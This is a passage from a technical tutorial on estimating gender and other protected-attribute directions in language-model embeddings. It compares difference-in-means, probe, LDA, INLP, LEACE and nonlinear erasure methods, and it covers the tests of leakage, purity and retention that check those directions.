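The other four pairs fell within the same ranges, 75–93% for definitions and 75–91% for stereotypes. Most of the pairs were chosen for their meaning, but they predicted stereotypes almost as well as definitions. In these embeddings, a direction estimated from plain gender words therefore also captures stereotypes.

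Standard PCA software subtracts the overall mean before computing principal components. If the input is the list of differences, this step removes the gender direction itself. In the three-coordinate example, every difference is (2, 0, 0), so nothing remains after subtraction. Centring each pair on its own midpoint, as in the formula above, avoids this problem.

The other risk is that squaring removes signs, so opposite style differences add up instead of cancelling. For the earlier differences (2, 0, 3) and (2, 0, −3), the squared gender components add up to 8 and the squared style components to 18, so the leading component is (0, 0, 1), which is pure style. Averaging the same two differences gives (2, 0, 0), which is pure gender.

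Running the analysis on the embeddings themselves, without pairs or labels, is riskier still, because whatever varies most will win. Liang, Dufter and Schütze, in *Monolingual and Multilingual Reduction of Gender Bias in Contextualized Representations*, illustrate this with artificial data in which the first component is unrelated to gender. Their alternative, DensRay, needs a gender label for each word but no matched pairs. It chooses the unit vector q that maximises

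$$\alpha_{\neq}\sum_{\text{different gender}}(q\cdot d_{vw})^2 \;-\; \alpha_{=}\sum_{\text{same gender}}(q\cdot d_{vw})^2$$

where d_vw is the difference between the embeddings of words v and w, and the two α's set the balance between the sums. Variation that also occurs between words of the same gender counts against a direction, so style would no longer win.

When the pairs are good, averaging their differences is simpler and safer than taking the first principal component. The eigenvalues are still a useful check. If the second is nearly as large as the first, the differences don't share one main direction and the pairs need rereading.

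### Fitting a classifier

The weights of a probe are another candidate. Logistic regression labels each text y_i = +1 or −1 and finds the weights w and offset b that minimise

$$\sum_i \log\!\big(1 + e^{-y_i(w\cdot h_i + b)}\big) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The penalty λ keeps the weights w small, and dividing w by its length gives the direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that this method uses every text to optimise classification, so it can separate the groups better than the line between their means.

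Many directions may classify the texts equally well. With 680 texts and 768 coordinates, a linear classifier can separate almost any labelling of the texts, including a random one. The direction it finds then depends on the penalty and a few borderline texts.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) adds an assumption, that both groups scatter around their means in the same way. The within-group covariance matrix Σ_w, which records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together, describes that scatter. LDA maximises the variance between groups relative to the variance within them, and for two groups the solution is:

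$$w = \Sigma_w^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

Multiplying by the inverse covariance gives less weight to noisy directions, but estimating the covariance takes a lot of data. For 768 coordinates, the covariance matrix has about 295,000 distinct entries, too many for a few hundred pairs to determine. With fewer texts than coordinates, the matrix has no inverse. The usual remedy is to add a multiple of the identity matrix before inverting. The larger that multiple, the closer the result comes to the difference in means, which *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) describes as the special case of LDA with equal variance in every direction.

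Either classifier is a reasonable choice for detecting the attribute in a single new text. Logistic regression makes fewer assumptions, while LDA has a closed-form solution and suits large collections. Many programs standardise the coordinates before fitting. Each weight must then be divided by its coordinate's standard deviation before the direction is compared with another. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) takes this step.

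### Why a probe's weights can point somewhere else

If the first coordinate in the three-coordinate example instead holds gender plus writing style, the formal text about the female nurse moves to (4, 1, 3) and its counterpart to (2, 1, 3). They still differ by (2, 0, 0), so the average still gives the direction (1, 0, 0).

A probe has to classify texts in every style, and here the first coordinate alone is a poor guide. A casual text about a woman, with style −3, scores −2 on it, below the formal text about a man. Subtracting the third coordinate from the first solves the problem:

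- formal, woman: 4 − 3 = 1
- formal, man: 2 − 3 = −1
- casual, woman: −2 − (−3) = 1

The best weights are therefore proportional to (1, 0, −1). The probe puts as much weight on style as on the coordinate that contains gender, only because this cancels noise. The cosine between the probe's direction and the difference in means is only 0.71.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses two terms for this that go back to work in neuroimaging by Haufe and colleagues in 2014. A probe's weights are a filter, the direction from which the concept is easiest to read. The difference in means is a pattern, the direction in which embeddings move when the concept changes. Multiplying by the covariance of the embeddings turns one into the other:

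$$a = \mathrm{Cov}(h)\,w$$

If gender, occupation and style vary independently, this formula turns (1, 0, −1) back into (1, 0, 0).

The gap between a probe's weights and the pattern computed from them is large in real models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared the two for 150 probes that separated "recovering" from "failed" hidden states, covering 25 tasks and three layers in each of two models. The median cosine between the pattern and the difference in means was 0.99, but the median cosine between the weights and the pattern was only 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other.

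The probe weights are also less stable than the difference in means. That paper trained each probe five times on overlapping parts of the data and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine between them was 0.82 to 0.84 for the weights and 0.99 for the difference in means. *Concept Direction Reliability* used a harder test, comparing directions from separate halves of the topics. For English texts with last-token pooling, in a model it labels E2B, the agreement was 0.52 for the weights and 0.86 for the difference in means. The layer was not chosen to suit the probe, so a probe might do somewhat better at another layer.

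None of those concepts was a protected attribute, but *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) studied gender, using short biographies embedded with BERT. Logistic regression and LEACE, an erasure method explained below, gave different subspaces, and gender was fully readable from both. Good classification accuracy therefore doesn't identify a unique gender direction.

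The pattern is the better choice for counterfactual pairs because we want to measure how an embedding moves when the attribute changes. *Shaping & Monitoring* reaches the same conclusion for specifying concepts. It tested directions ranging from the filter to the pattern on Waterbirds, a set of bird images, and results improved steadily as the direction got closer to the pattern.

The filter has one advantage, which is that it can correct for style differences within a pair. Suppose that in the leaky example, rewriting a sentence to be about a woman also raises its formality by 1, so that the pair differs by (3, 0, 1). The projection onto (1, 0, 0) changes by 3, which overstates the gender change of 2, while the weights (1, 0, −1) give exactly 2. The filter loses this advantage when the pairs hold style fixed, and it is usually easier to correct the pairs than to estimate a filter precisely.

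### Directions found by erasing the attribute

Three further methods come from work on removing an attribute from embeddings. Each finds the directions whose removal stops a linear probe from predicting the attribute, and those directions serve as an estimate of where the embeddings encode it.

The oldest of the three is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), by Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*. It trains a linear classifier for the attribute, removes the component of every embedding along the classifier's weights, and trains a new classifier on what is left. It stops when no classifier can beat always guessing the larger group. With two groups, each round gives one unit vector w_i at right angles to the earlier ones, and after m rounds the remaining embedding is:

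$$h' = \Big(I - \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i w_i^{\top}\Big)h$$

Each round of INLP optimises classification, so the direction it removes is a filter. In the leaky example, the first round removes (1, 0, −1) and leaves half of the gender signal in the first coordinate and half in the third. A second round then has to remove (1, 0, 1), which also removes writing style.

Real embeddings need many more rounds. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 for word embeddings and 300 for biographies embedded with BERT, and concluded that gender spans dozens to hundreds of directions. As evidence, they showed that removing ten learned directions cut a classifier's accuracy to 54.4%, while removing the directions from the ten hand-picked word pairs of 2016 left it at 80.7%.

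Later work weakened the conclusion about dimensions. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head* (2022) found that a single projection along the difference in means removed gender information about as well as the 35 rounds of INLP. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) found that removing one direction was enough for BERT embeddings of biographies, while INLP needed to remove about 100.

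They also gave a proof for linear regression, where the rows of X are the centred embeddings and y holds the labels. INLP first removes the direction of the regression weights, (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. The best direction to remove is Xᵀy, the covariance between embeddings and labels, which for two groups is proportional to the difference in means. The regression weights are the filter from earlier, and the covariance is the pattern. Much of the apparent spread of gender over many dimensions came from removing the filter instead of the pattern.

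Their own method, R-LACE, sets up a game between a classifier with weights θ and a projection P that removes k dimensions:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{P}\;\sum_{n}\ell\big(y_n,\; g^{-1}(\theta^{\top}P\,x_n)\big)$$

The loss ℓ measures the classifier's errors, and g⁻¹ turns the classifier's score into a probability. Training adjusts the classifier to minimize the loss and the projection P to maximize it. Projections are awkward to search over because their eigenvalues must all be 0 or 1. R-LACE therefore allows eigenvalues between 0 and 1, alternates gradient steps on the classifier and P, and moves P back into the allowed set after each step on P.

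*LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure, 2023) replaced the game with a formula. It rests on the theorem that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same mean embedding. The "if" direction has a short proof. With a convex loss, a linear classifier does at least as badly on the full data as it would if every text's embedding were replaced by its group's mean. If the means are equal, those replacements are all identical, so the classifier can only make a constant guess.

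An orthogonal projection that removes one dimension and leaves no linear trace of a binary attribute must therefore remove exactly the direction of the difference in means. R-LACE with k = 1 searches for this same direction, but subtracting one group's mean from the other's gives it directly, so there is little reason to run R-LACE for a binary attribute.

LEACE then asks which of all the possible linear edits changes the embeddings least, in mean squared distance. The answer has three steps. Whitening comes first and transforms the embeddings so that every direction has variance 1 and no two are correlated. LEACE then removes the directions that covary with the attribute, and finally undoes the whitening. With W as the whitening matrix, Σ_XZ the covariance between embeddings and group labels, W⁺ the pseudoinverse of W and 𝐏 the right-angled projection onto the columns of WΣ_XZ:

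$$r(x) = x - W^{+}\,\mathbf{P}_{W\Sigma_{XZ}}\,W\,(x-\mu)$$

For two groups this simplifies, where Σ is the covariance of all the embeddings (assuming it has an inverse) and μ their mean:

$$r(x) = x - \delta\;\frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

The fraction measures how much of the attribute a text contains, using a filter with the same direction as in LDA. The edit moves the text's embedding along the vector δ in front of the fraction, which is called the pattern. The filter and the pattern usually point in different directions, so the projection is usually oblique rather than orthogonal.

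The leaky example shows what each method does to the pair about the nurse, again with gender, occupation and style independent and averaging zero:

| Method | Woman's text, (4, 1, 3) before | Man's text, (2, 1, 3) before |
|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | (3.5, 1, 3.5) | (2.5, 1, 2.5) |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Difference in means, or R-LACE with k = 1 | (0, 1, 3) | (0, 1, 3) |
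| LEACE | (3, 1, 3) | (3, 1, 3) |

LEACE makes the smallest edit that erases gender because it subtracts only the gender component from each text's embedding and leaves the first coordinate, which holds style, unchanged.

For two groups, LEACE removes the direction δ, so it gives the same estimate of the attribute direction as the difference in means. It is the method to choose for editing embeddings with little damage. *MANCE* (2026) notes that erasing only linear information has limits, such as leaving the groups with different variances. SPLINCE extends LEACE for cases where the edited embeddings must still support a task such as predicting occupation. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes it as LEACE with the added requirement that the embeddings' covariance with the task stays unchanged.

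### Weighting texts by the model's own answers

All the estimators so far depend on labels or pairs that people supply. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs*, instead label prompts using the model's answers. Each prompt contains a question about which gender a sentence indicates and ends with the start of an answer, such as "The gender described is". The disparity score s_x is the probability that the next token is a female word minus the probability that it is a male word. Prompts scoring above 0.05 form the female set F, those scoring below −0.05 form the male set M, and the rest are neutral.

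For each set, the method takes a weighted average of last-token hidden states, measured from the average neutral state h̄₀:

$$v_F = \frac{\sum_{x\in F} s_x\,(h_x-\bar h_0)}{\sum_{x\in F} s_x}, \qquad v = \frac{v_F}{\lVert v_F\rVert} - \frac{v_M}{\lVert v_M\rVert}$$

Sentences that the model rates as clearly gendered get more weight than borderline ones. The method doesn't require collecting labels, but it does require next-token probabilities, so it can't be used on a plain embedding model.

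Cyberey and colleagues claim that the weighted direction correlates more strongly with biased outputs than the difference in means does. On separate prompts, they correlated each prompt's projection with its disparity score. The weighted direction had the higher correlation in six of eight models and tied in the other two. The correlation rose most in Qwen-7B, from 0.69 to 0.88. It rose from 0.84 to 0.98 in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 0.96 to 0.97 in Granite-3.1-8B.

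The improvement is believable, but it is weaker evidence about bias than claimed. The model is asked about gender, so it gets a high disparity score for correctly answering "female" when it reads "she". The weights also come from the same kind of score that the test uses, which favours the weighted method. The difference in means that it beat was computed from two sets of different sentences, so it could also reflect differences in content, which counterfactual pairs prevent. It is not yet clear whether weighting still helps with well-matched pairs, or for outputs such as a hiring score. The published abstract reports that the approach also generalises to racial bias.

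### Layer, pooling and centring

An attribute direction is specific to one layer of one model. Liang and colleagues computed a separate direction for every layer of BERT, using 5,000 occurrences of 46 gendered words in Wikipedia. Removing the direction at a single layer had the most effect in layers 7 to 10 of the 12-layer version. Cyberey and colleagues scored every layer by how often the sign of the projection disagreed with the model's answer, giving more weight to prompts with strong answers. They chose layer 25 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, much later than the layer Sadeghi and Becker fixed for their concepts, which was a little under halfway through the model. A late layer makes sense when the test concerns the next word. With a dedicated embedding model, there is no layer to choose because only the final output matters.

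Anyone who searches over layers should choose the layer on one set of texts and report results on another. Otherwise, part of the best layer's measured advantage will be due to chance.

Pooling can matter as much as the estimator. In *Concept Direction Reliability*, switching from last-token to mean pooling lowered the agreement between halves for the E2B model from 0.86 to 0.72 in English and from 0.71 to 0.40 in Hausa. In Yoruba, agreement was only 0.11 even with last-token pooling and the difference in means, so a method that works well in English may give little more than noise in another language.

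The last token's embedding is also easier to focus on the attribute, because a prompt can end just before the model would output the gender. This gives a strong signal, but one specific to a model that is about to output gender. For a system that ranks ordinary résumés, it is better to estimate the direction from résumés without such a prompt.

Centring means subtracting an average embedding before projecting. It doesn't change the difference in means or any paired shift, because the same average is subtracted from both embeddings and cancels. It matters a great deal when someone labels a single text "female" if its projection is positive and "male" if it is negative, because zero isn't guaranteed to be neutral. In the embedding that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied, the words "male" and "female" both had positive (female) projections, and the projection of "female" was larger.

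Cyberey and colleagues had the same problem when they applied a direction to a new task, filling in missing pronouns in sentences about occupations. In Qwen-1.8B, the projections correlated at 0.82 with the model's preference for "she" over "he", but most were above zero, even for sentences where the model preferred "he". Subtracting the average embedding of a third of the new examples corrected much of the misalignment. Paired shifts avoid this problem, which is a good reason to report them instead of single projections.

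### More than two groups

Religion and race have more than two values, and one direction can't generally capture all the differences between three groups. Suppose the average embeddings of texts about Muslims, Jews and Hindus are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2) in some plane. The three differences between them are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−2, 2). The third is the second minus the first, so the groups differ in two dimensions.

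An attribute with k groups needs up to k − 1 dimensions. The differences between the group means and the overall mean, weighted by group size, add up to zero, so the last one follows from the others. The subspace can be found from the singular value decomposition Y = USVᵀ, where the columns of Y are these differences before weighting. If U keeps only the columns with nonzero singular values, the projection onto the subspace is UUᵀ. Naowarat and colleagues use this step to turn several estimators into projections. For LDA, the columns of Y are instead the leading eigenvectors of Σ_w⁻¹Σ_b, where Σ_b is the covariance of the group means. The 2016 formula for principal components also works for more than two groups, since its sets D_i can have any number of members.

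With more than two groups, the choice of estimator has an even larger effect on the number of dimensions removed than it does with two. *LEACE* reports an experiment on 18 parts of speech in BERT, in which LEACE removed 17 dimensions (k − 1). INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by guessing.

The alternative is to estimate one direction for each pair of groups. *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for race in models that process images, fitting a logistic regression for each pair at every layer. Five groups then need ten directions, although these span at most four dimensions if they are differences between group means.

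A subspace is the right form for erasing the attribute, while pair directions are better for measuring paired shifts. Projecting onto a subspace gives a vector, which has no single sign to indicate which group a text moved towards. For Muslim–Jewish pairs, projecting onto the Muslim–Jewish direction gives one number whose sign does indicate this, though the number means little for a text that mentions Hindus.

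Age is ordered, so a researcher can also treat it as a number instead of dividing people into groups. The direction is then the covariance between the embeddings and age, the Xᵀy of the regression case above. This keeps a single dimension, but it assumes that embeddings move steadily in one direction as people get older. If texts about the middle-aged differ from texts about both the young and the old, one direction can't capture that difference, and three age groups with two dimensions will fit better.

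## Checking that the direction captures the attribute and little else

An estimator returns a direction for any two groups of texts, even if they were split at random. So before we use a direction to measure bias, we need to check it on texts that weren't used to estimate it. The direction should capture most of what the embedding encodes about the attribute, and little else.

### Four tests

Naowarat and colleagues divide each embedding into the part that lies along the attribute direction and the remainder. (For more than two groups, a subspace takes the place of the direction.) They train linear probes on each part, some to predict the attribute and some to predict another property, such as the person's profession. This gives four scores:

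| Test | What it measures | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | Accuracy for gender, using only the direction | Same as with the whole embedding | Same as always guessing the larger group |
| Leakage | Accuracy for gender, using only the remainder | Same as always guessing the larger group | Same as with the whole embedding |
| Purity | Error rate for profession, using only the direction | Same as always guessing the commonest profession | Same as with the whole embedding |
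| Interference | Error rate for profession, using only the remainder | Same as with the whole embedding | Same as always guessing the commonest profession |

Retention and purity should be high, and leakage and interference should be low. Papers on erasure usually report leakage and interference, which they call "guardedness" and "collateral damage", but not retention or purity.

The scores can be interpreted only by comparison with their best and worst cases, which differ between models and tasks. For example, if a probe can barely predict an attribute from the whole embedding, leakage will be low for any direction.

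### Gender in short biographies

The usual test dataset is Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues gathered from the web in 2019. Each biography has a profession label, one of 28, and a binary gender label based on the pronouns in the text. The version that Ravfogel and colleagues used has 393,423 biographies, with 65% for training, 10% for development and 25% for testing.

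Naowarat and colleagues embedded the biographies with BERT, using the summary token at the start. These are their results for gender, in per cent:

| Estimator | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | 60.3 | 99.1 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 | 70.0 | 25.5 |
| LDA | 99.3 | 99.0 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Covariance with the label (difference in means) | 99.1 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
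| LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| *Best case* | 99.1 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| *Worst case* | 53.5 | 99.1 | 25.3 | 70.0 |

A probe can predict gender almost perfectly from the direction that logistic regression finds in BERT's embeddings. But when that direction is removed, a new probe still predicts gender with 98.7% accuracy. The LEACE direction predicts gender just as well, and removing it lowers a new probe's accuracy to 58.6%, compared with 53.5% for guessing. BERT's embeddings therefore encode gender in several directions. Naowarat and colleagues point out that much of the earlier work described a concept's geometry from a probe's weights alone, so its conclusions may not hold for other directions that encode the same concept.

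LEACE has the same retention as LDA and the same leakage as the difference in means, because its formula combines the two.

Fine-tuning BERT (training it further) to predict professions makes the choice between LDA and the difference in means matter more. Retention then falls to 72.9% for the difference in means but stays at 95.9% for LDA and LEACE. Projecting a single biography onto the difference in means is then a poor way to tell its subject's gender, because other content also moves texts along that direction. This affects the shift between paired sentences much less, because most of that content cancels.

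Purity and interference look excellent for every estimator in the table, including the random subspace. These scores are weak evidence, because one or two dimensions are too few to distinguish 28 professions, and removing them from 768 has little effect. Testing the profession subspace for gender information shows that the two attributes overlap. A probe using only LEACE's profession subspace, which has many more dimensions, gets gender wrong 26.6% of the time, compared with 46.5% for guessing. Erasing that subspace raises the error rate for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%.

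A test of whether a direction captures only the protected attribute should use another property with two values, such as nurse or surgeon, long or short, or formal or casual. It also helps to hold the protected attribute fixed. If male nurses project further towards "female" than male surgeons do, the direction captures some information about occupation as well as gender.

Accuracy near 100% also hides changes in how easily a probe can read the attribute. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* avoids this by measuring how many bits it takes to send the gender labels to someone who has the embeddings and retrains a probe after each batch. The easier gender is to learn from the embeddings, the shorter the message. At the last layer of the larger BERT model, the embeddings shortened the message about 23-fold. Fine-tuning on professions sharply reduced this compression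 in every model tested, often to below that of a network fine-tuned from random weights. In contrast, Naowarat and colleagues' probe accuracy for gender fell only from 99.1% to 96.1% after the same kind of fine-tuning.

### Splitting the texts three ways

Naowarat and colleagues estimated each subspace on one set of biographies, trained the probes on a second and scored them on a third. Earlier papers on erasure, including *LEACE*, often used the same texts to estimate the subspace and to train the probe. LEACE makes the group means exactly equal on those texts, so its leakage there is zero by construction. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that a probe's failure on the texts used for fitting is no evidence about leakage on new texts.

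The guarantee fails on new texts because their means differ slightly from the sample's. Suppose the true difference between the mean embeddings of texts about women and texts about men is (2, 0, 0), but the difference in the sample is (2, 0, 0.2) because its texts about women happen to be a little more formal. Removing the estimated direction makes the two sample means equal, but leaves a difference of about (0.02, 0, −0.20) on new texts. A probe trained on enough new texts can detect even this small difference, especially if the third coordinate varies little otherwise. Larger samples reduce the error, but embeddings with more coordinates have more places where it can occur.

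For gender in the original BERT, the leakage of 58.6% was only about five points above guessing. After fine-tuning, it was 68.5%, or 15 points above. The largest failure was in speech, where Naowarat and colleagues tried to erase the speaker's identity from the embeddings of the HuBERT model. When they estimated the subspace on the same recordings used to train the probe, leakage was 2.7%, no better than guessing. When they estimated it from 40 other speakers, leakage was 54.4%, and with 1,172 other speakers it was still 39.7%.

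Speaker identity is an unusually hard case because every new speaker is a new group. Counterfactual pairs have a milder version of this problem with names and templates. A direction estimated from Sarah/David and Emily/James may partly encode those four names, and testing on the same names would not reveal this. The same can happen with the wording of a template. It is safest to assign each template and each set of names to only one of the three parts, and to keep both members of a pair in the same part.

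### Leakage across a collection and within a profession

A probe may fail to predict gender across all the biographies but still predict it well among the nurses. Ravfogel and colleagues warned of this in 2020 and changed their method to train each round's classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession.

The three-coordinate example (gender, occupation, style) shows how the difference in means can mix gender with occupation. Suppose there are equally many nurses and engineers, and 80% of the nurses and 20% of the engineers are women. Women then average 0.6 on the occupation coordinate and men −0.6, so the difference in means is (2, 1.2, 0). Removing this direction makes the overall means equal. But a woman and a man in the same job, who used to differ by (2, 0, 0), now differ by about (0.53, −0.88, 0), so a probe trained only on nurses can still separate the women from the men.

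Counterfactual pairs keep the occupation fixed, so they give the direction (1, 0, 0). Within each occupation, removing this direction eliminates all information about gender. Across the whole collection, however, a probe can still predict gender with 80% accuracy by labeling every nurse a woman and every engineer a man.

No linear method can remove both kinds of leakage and keep the occupation. He et al. prove this for any binary task and attribute that are statistically associated. If the edited embeddings have no linear trace of the attribute overall and none within each task group, they have no linear trace of the task either. Their experiments used images, but the proof applies to any embeddings. Across 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities, the attribute remained readable within task groups after LEACE in all four models. The stronger the association, the more the results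 of the overall and within-group tests differed.

If a direction estimated from counterfactual pairs leaks on ordinary biographies, that may only mean that women and men in the collection have different jobs. We should therefore run the leakage test separately within each profession, or on a collection with the same share of women in every profession. High leakage in either case is a problem, because it means the direction has missed part of what changes in the embedding when only gender changes.

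### Whether one straight direction is enough

All of these tests use linear probes, so they can't detect an attribute the embeddings encode only nonlinearly. Suppose texts about women are split evenly between +3 and −3 on some coordinate, and texts about men between +1 and −1. Both groups average zero, so logistic regression finds nothing, but distance from zero identifies the group every time.

Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer, in *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models*, looked for such cases by comparing a linear layer with a small neural network with one hidden layer. They ran both on eight datasets, using embeddings from 11 model families, including BERT, Llama and OpenAI's embedding models. They scored both by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives the share of texts that carry the label. The ranges below run from the lowest-scoring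 model family to the highest.

| Dataset | Score of the linear layer | Neural network minus linear layer |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in Bios (binary gender) | 0.97 to 1.00 | 0.00 |
| WinoQueer (statements about LGBTQ+ people) | 0.99 to 1.00 | −0.02 to 0.00 |
| StereoSet | 0.54 to 0.99 | −0.04 to 0.06 |
| TwitterAAE (African American English) | 0.50 to 0.94 | 0.00 to 0.10 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.24 to 0.80 | −0.15 to 0.03 |
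| Jigsaw (groups mentioned in online comments) | 0.16 to 0.60 | −0.02 to 0.09 |
| SBIC (groups targeted by hate speech) | 0.08 to 0.31 | −0.05 to 0.02 |
| ImplicitHate (groups targeted by hate speech) | 0.11 to 0.23 | −0.03 to 0.01 |

Across all the results, the linear layer did very slightly better than the neural network. Most of what we know about attribute directions comes from binary gender in biographies, which is about the easiest case because the labels come from pronouns. Directions for religion or disability are unlikely to give results as good as those in the BERT experiment.

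The low scores on hate speech are more likely due to the labels than to nonlinear encoding of the groups, since the neural network couldn't predict the groups either. SBIC and ImplicitHate label only the groups that a text attacks, so the probe has to distinguish an attack on Muslims from a mention of them, and annotators often disagree about such texts. Schröder and colleagues found no clear link between a group's score and how common the group was in the dataset.

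OpenAI's embedding models scored best on most of the other datasets but no better than chance on the African American English tweets, where four other model families scored above 0.9. Schröder and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's models may lose dialect information before the last layer. Several families have no scores on these tweets because training failed to converge.

In a second experiment, Schröder and colleagues trained both classifiers on one dataset and tested them on the others, using models where the neural network had looked better. When trained on Jigsaw, the neural network scored 0.116 higher than the linear layer on new Jigsaw texts and 0.04 to 0.07 higher on the other datasets, so it had learned something general. When trained on SBIC, it did worse than the linear layer on most datasets, by as much as 0.144 on ImplicitHate. Jigsaw is 10 to 20 times as large as SBIC or ImplicitHate.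 With only a few hundred counterfactual pairs, a neural network is more likely to learn quirks of the pairs than a real nonlinear pattern, so it makes sense to start with a linear probe.

### What remains after the direction is gone

The best-known objection to gender directions comes from experiments in *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019). Gonen and Goldberg took word embeddings from which Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed the gender direction, and left out words like "mother" that are gendered by definition. They then used a standard algorithm to sort the 500 words that had been most female before the removal and the 500 that had been most male into two clusters, without labels. The clusters matched the original gender leaning for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the removal. In another test, a non-linear classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the leaning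 of 4,000 others with 88.88% accuracy, compared with 98.25% before the removal.

Removing one direction out of 300 hardly changes how similar most words are to each other. After the removal, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's association with gender but does not determine it, and that removing the direction mostly hides the bias.

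They are right about removal, because someone who promises that a system can no longer sort people by gender also has to deal with topics associated with gender. The result is less damaging for measurement. The most female words included "petite", "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male ones included "rookie", "training camp" and "journeyman". An algorithm could separate many of these by topic alone, with bodies and clothes in one group and sport in the other. A direction meant to capture what changes between "she" and "he" should not capture these differences in topic.

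Later methods removed the clusters. Ravfogel and colleagues labelled thousands of words by their original gender leaning and ran INLP on them. The match between clusters and gender, where 100% is a perfect match, fell from 100% to 0.31%. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* reports that a single projection along the difference in means reduced it to 0.53%. The clusters had remained because the original direction, estimated from ten word pairs, missed much of what the labelled words had in common.

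Two of the problems found in 2019 were harder to fix. A small neural network could still recover the words' gender leaning with 85.0% accuracy after INLP, compared with 81.6% after the single projection. Occupations also kept much the same neighbours. The correlation between an occupation's original leaning and the share of male or female words around it fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

Non-linear erasure can remove much more, but it can also make the embeddings worse at representing meaning. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), a classifier could still predict gender from word embeddings with 96.3% accuracy after LEACE, but with only about 53% after two non-linear methods, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The non-linear methods also reduced the embeddings' agreement with human judgements of word similarity from 0.70 to below 0.60, while LEACE left it at 0.69.

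*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) shows that several non-linear methods also left women and men distinguishable within each profession in the Bias in Bios dataset. The paper's method, Obliviator, trains an encoder in repeated steps to reduce a measure of any statistical dependence on gender, linear or non-linear. It made the two groups overlap while keeping the professions separate.

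*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) reports a better trade-off than Obliviator without using profession labels. The method trains an encoder whose output should be independent of gender, and a decoder that has to rebuild the original embedding from that output plus the gender label. The paper proves that if the rebuilding and the independence are both perfect, the encoder has removed gender and nothing else. The proof also assumes that gender is independent of everything else in the text, which is false for biographies, and real training only approaches the ideal conditions. There is reason to doubt that any method can guarantee complete erasure, because embeddings could in principle encode an attribute like a ciphertext that no practical classifier can decode (*LEACE*).

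A nonlinear trace of the attribute can affect a deep network that takes the embedding as input, but not a search engine that compares embeddings by dot product.

### Turning edited embeddings back into text

Purity tests find only the properties that someone thought to test. *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals* (Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to look for others. The method embeds a biography, changes the gender in the embedding, and turns the result back into text. One model guesses the text, then a second model repeatedly embeds the guess, compares it with the target embedding, and revises it.

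LEACE erases gender from the embeddings. MiMiC gives the embeddings of one gender the same mean and covariance as those of the other, and MiMiC+ then pushes them further along the difference in means. For example, the biography of a Florida lawyer named Barry Wax doesn't mention his field of law. After MiMiC, the text decoded from the edited embedding is about a "Ms. Wax", whose fields include employment, bankruptcy and family law. After MiMiC+, she works in "all areas of family law", including child custody.

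To see whether such changes were typical, Avitan and colleagues counted words in thousands of recovered biographies. They compared the edited biographies with ones recovered without an edit, to account for reconstruction errors. Names and pronouns changed most, as intended. But edits towards "female" also made "maternal" more common and "enterprise" and "hardware" less common, and they often changed a doctor's title from "Dr." to "Ms." Edits towards "male" added "developer".

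Human readers confirmed that the MiMiC edits worked, judging 82% of women's biographies to be about men after the edits, compared with 3% before. After LEACE erasure, they judged 66% of women's biographies to be about men, up from 11%, and only 8% to be unclear. Removing the linear trace of gender from an embedding therefore doesn't usually make the resulting text gender-neutral, probably because the inversion model still has to produce a pronoun.

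The method's weak point is the inversion model, which sometimes changes numbers and places even without an edit. Avitan and colleagues also trained it on Bias in Bios, where women's biographies often mention family law, so the model may add family law when an embedding indicates a woman. Comparing with unedited biographies doesn't rule this out, because it corrects only for errors the model makes without a change of gender. The edits also came from the averages of women's and men's biographies, which differ in profession. A direction estimated from counterfactual pairs should add fewer stereotypes, though Avitan and colleagues didn't test one.

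Counterfactual pairs allow a similar check without an inversion model, because each text has a real counterpart. We can add the average paired difference δ to the embedding of the man's version and compare the result with the embedding of the woman's version. On pairs that weren't used to estimate δ, the errors should look random. If pairs about nurses share one error and pairs about engineers share another, then changing the gender shifts the embedding differently for different jobs, and a single direction will overstate the shift for some jobs and understate it for others.

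## Measuring how far outputs depend on the direction

Even when a direction passes these checks, a search ranking or a hiring decision may not change with the attribute. To test whether it does, we run the system on counterfactual pairs and record the difference in its outputs. We then run it again with the projections onto the direction held fixed and measure how much of the difference remains.

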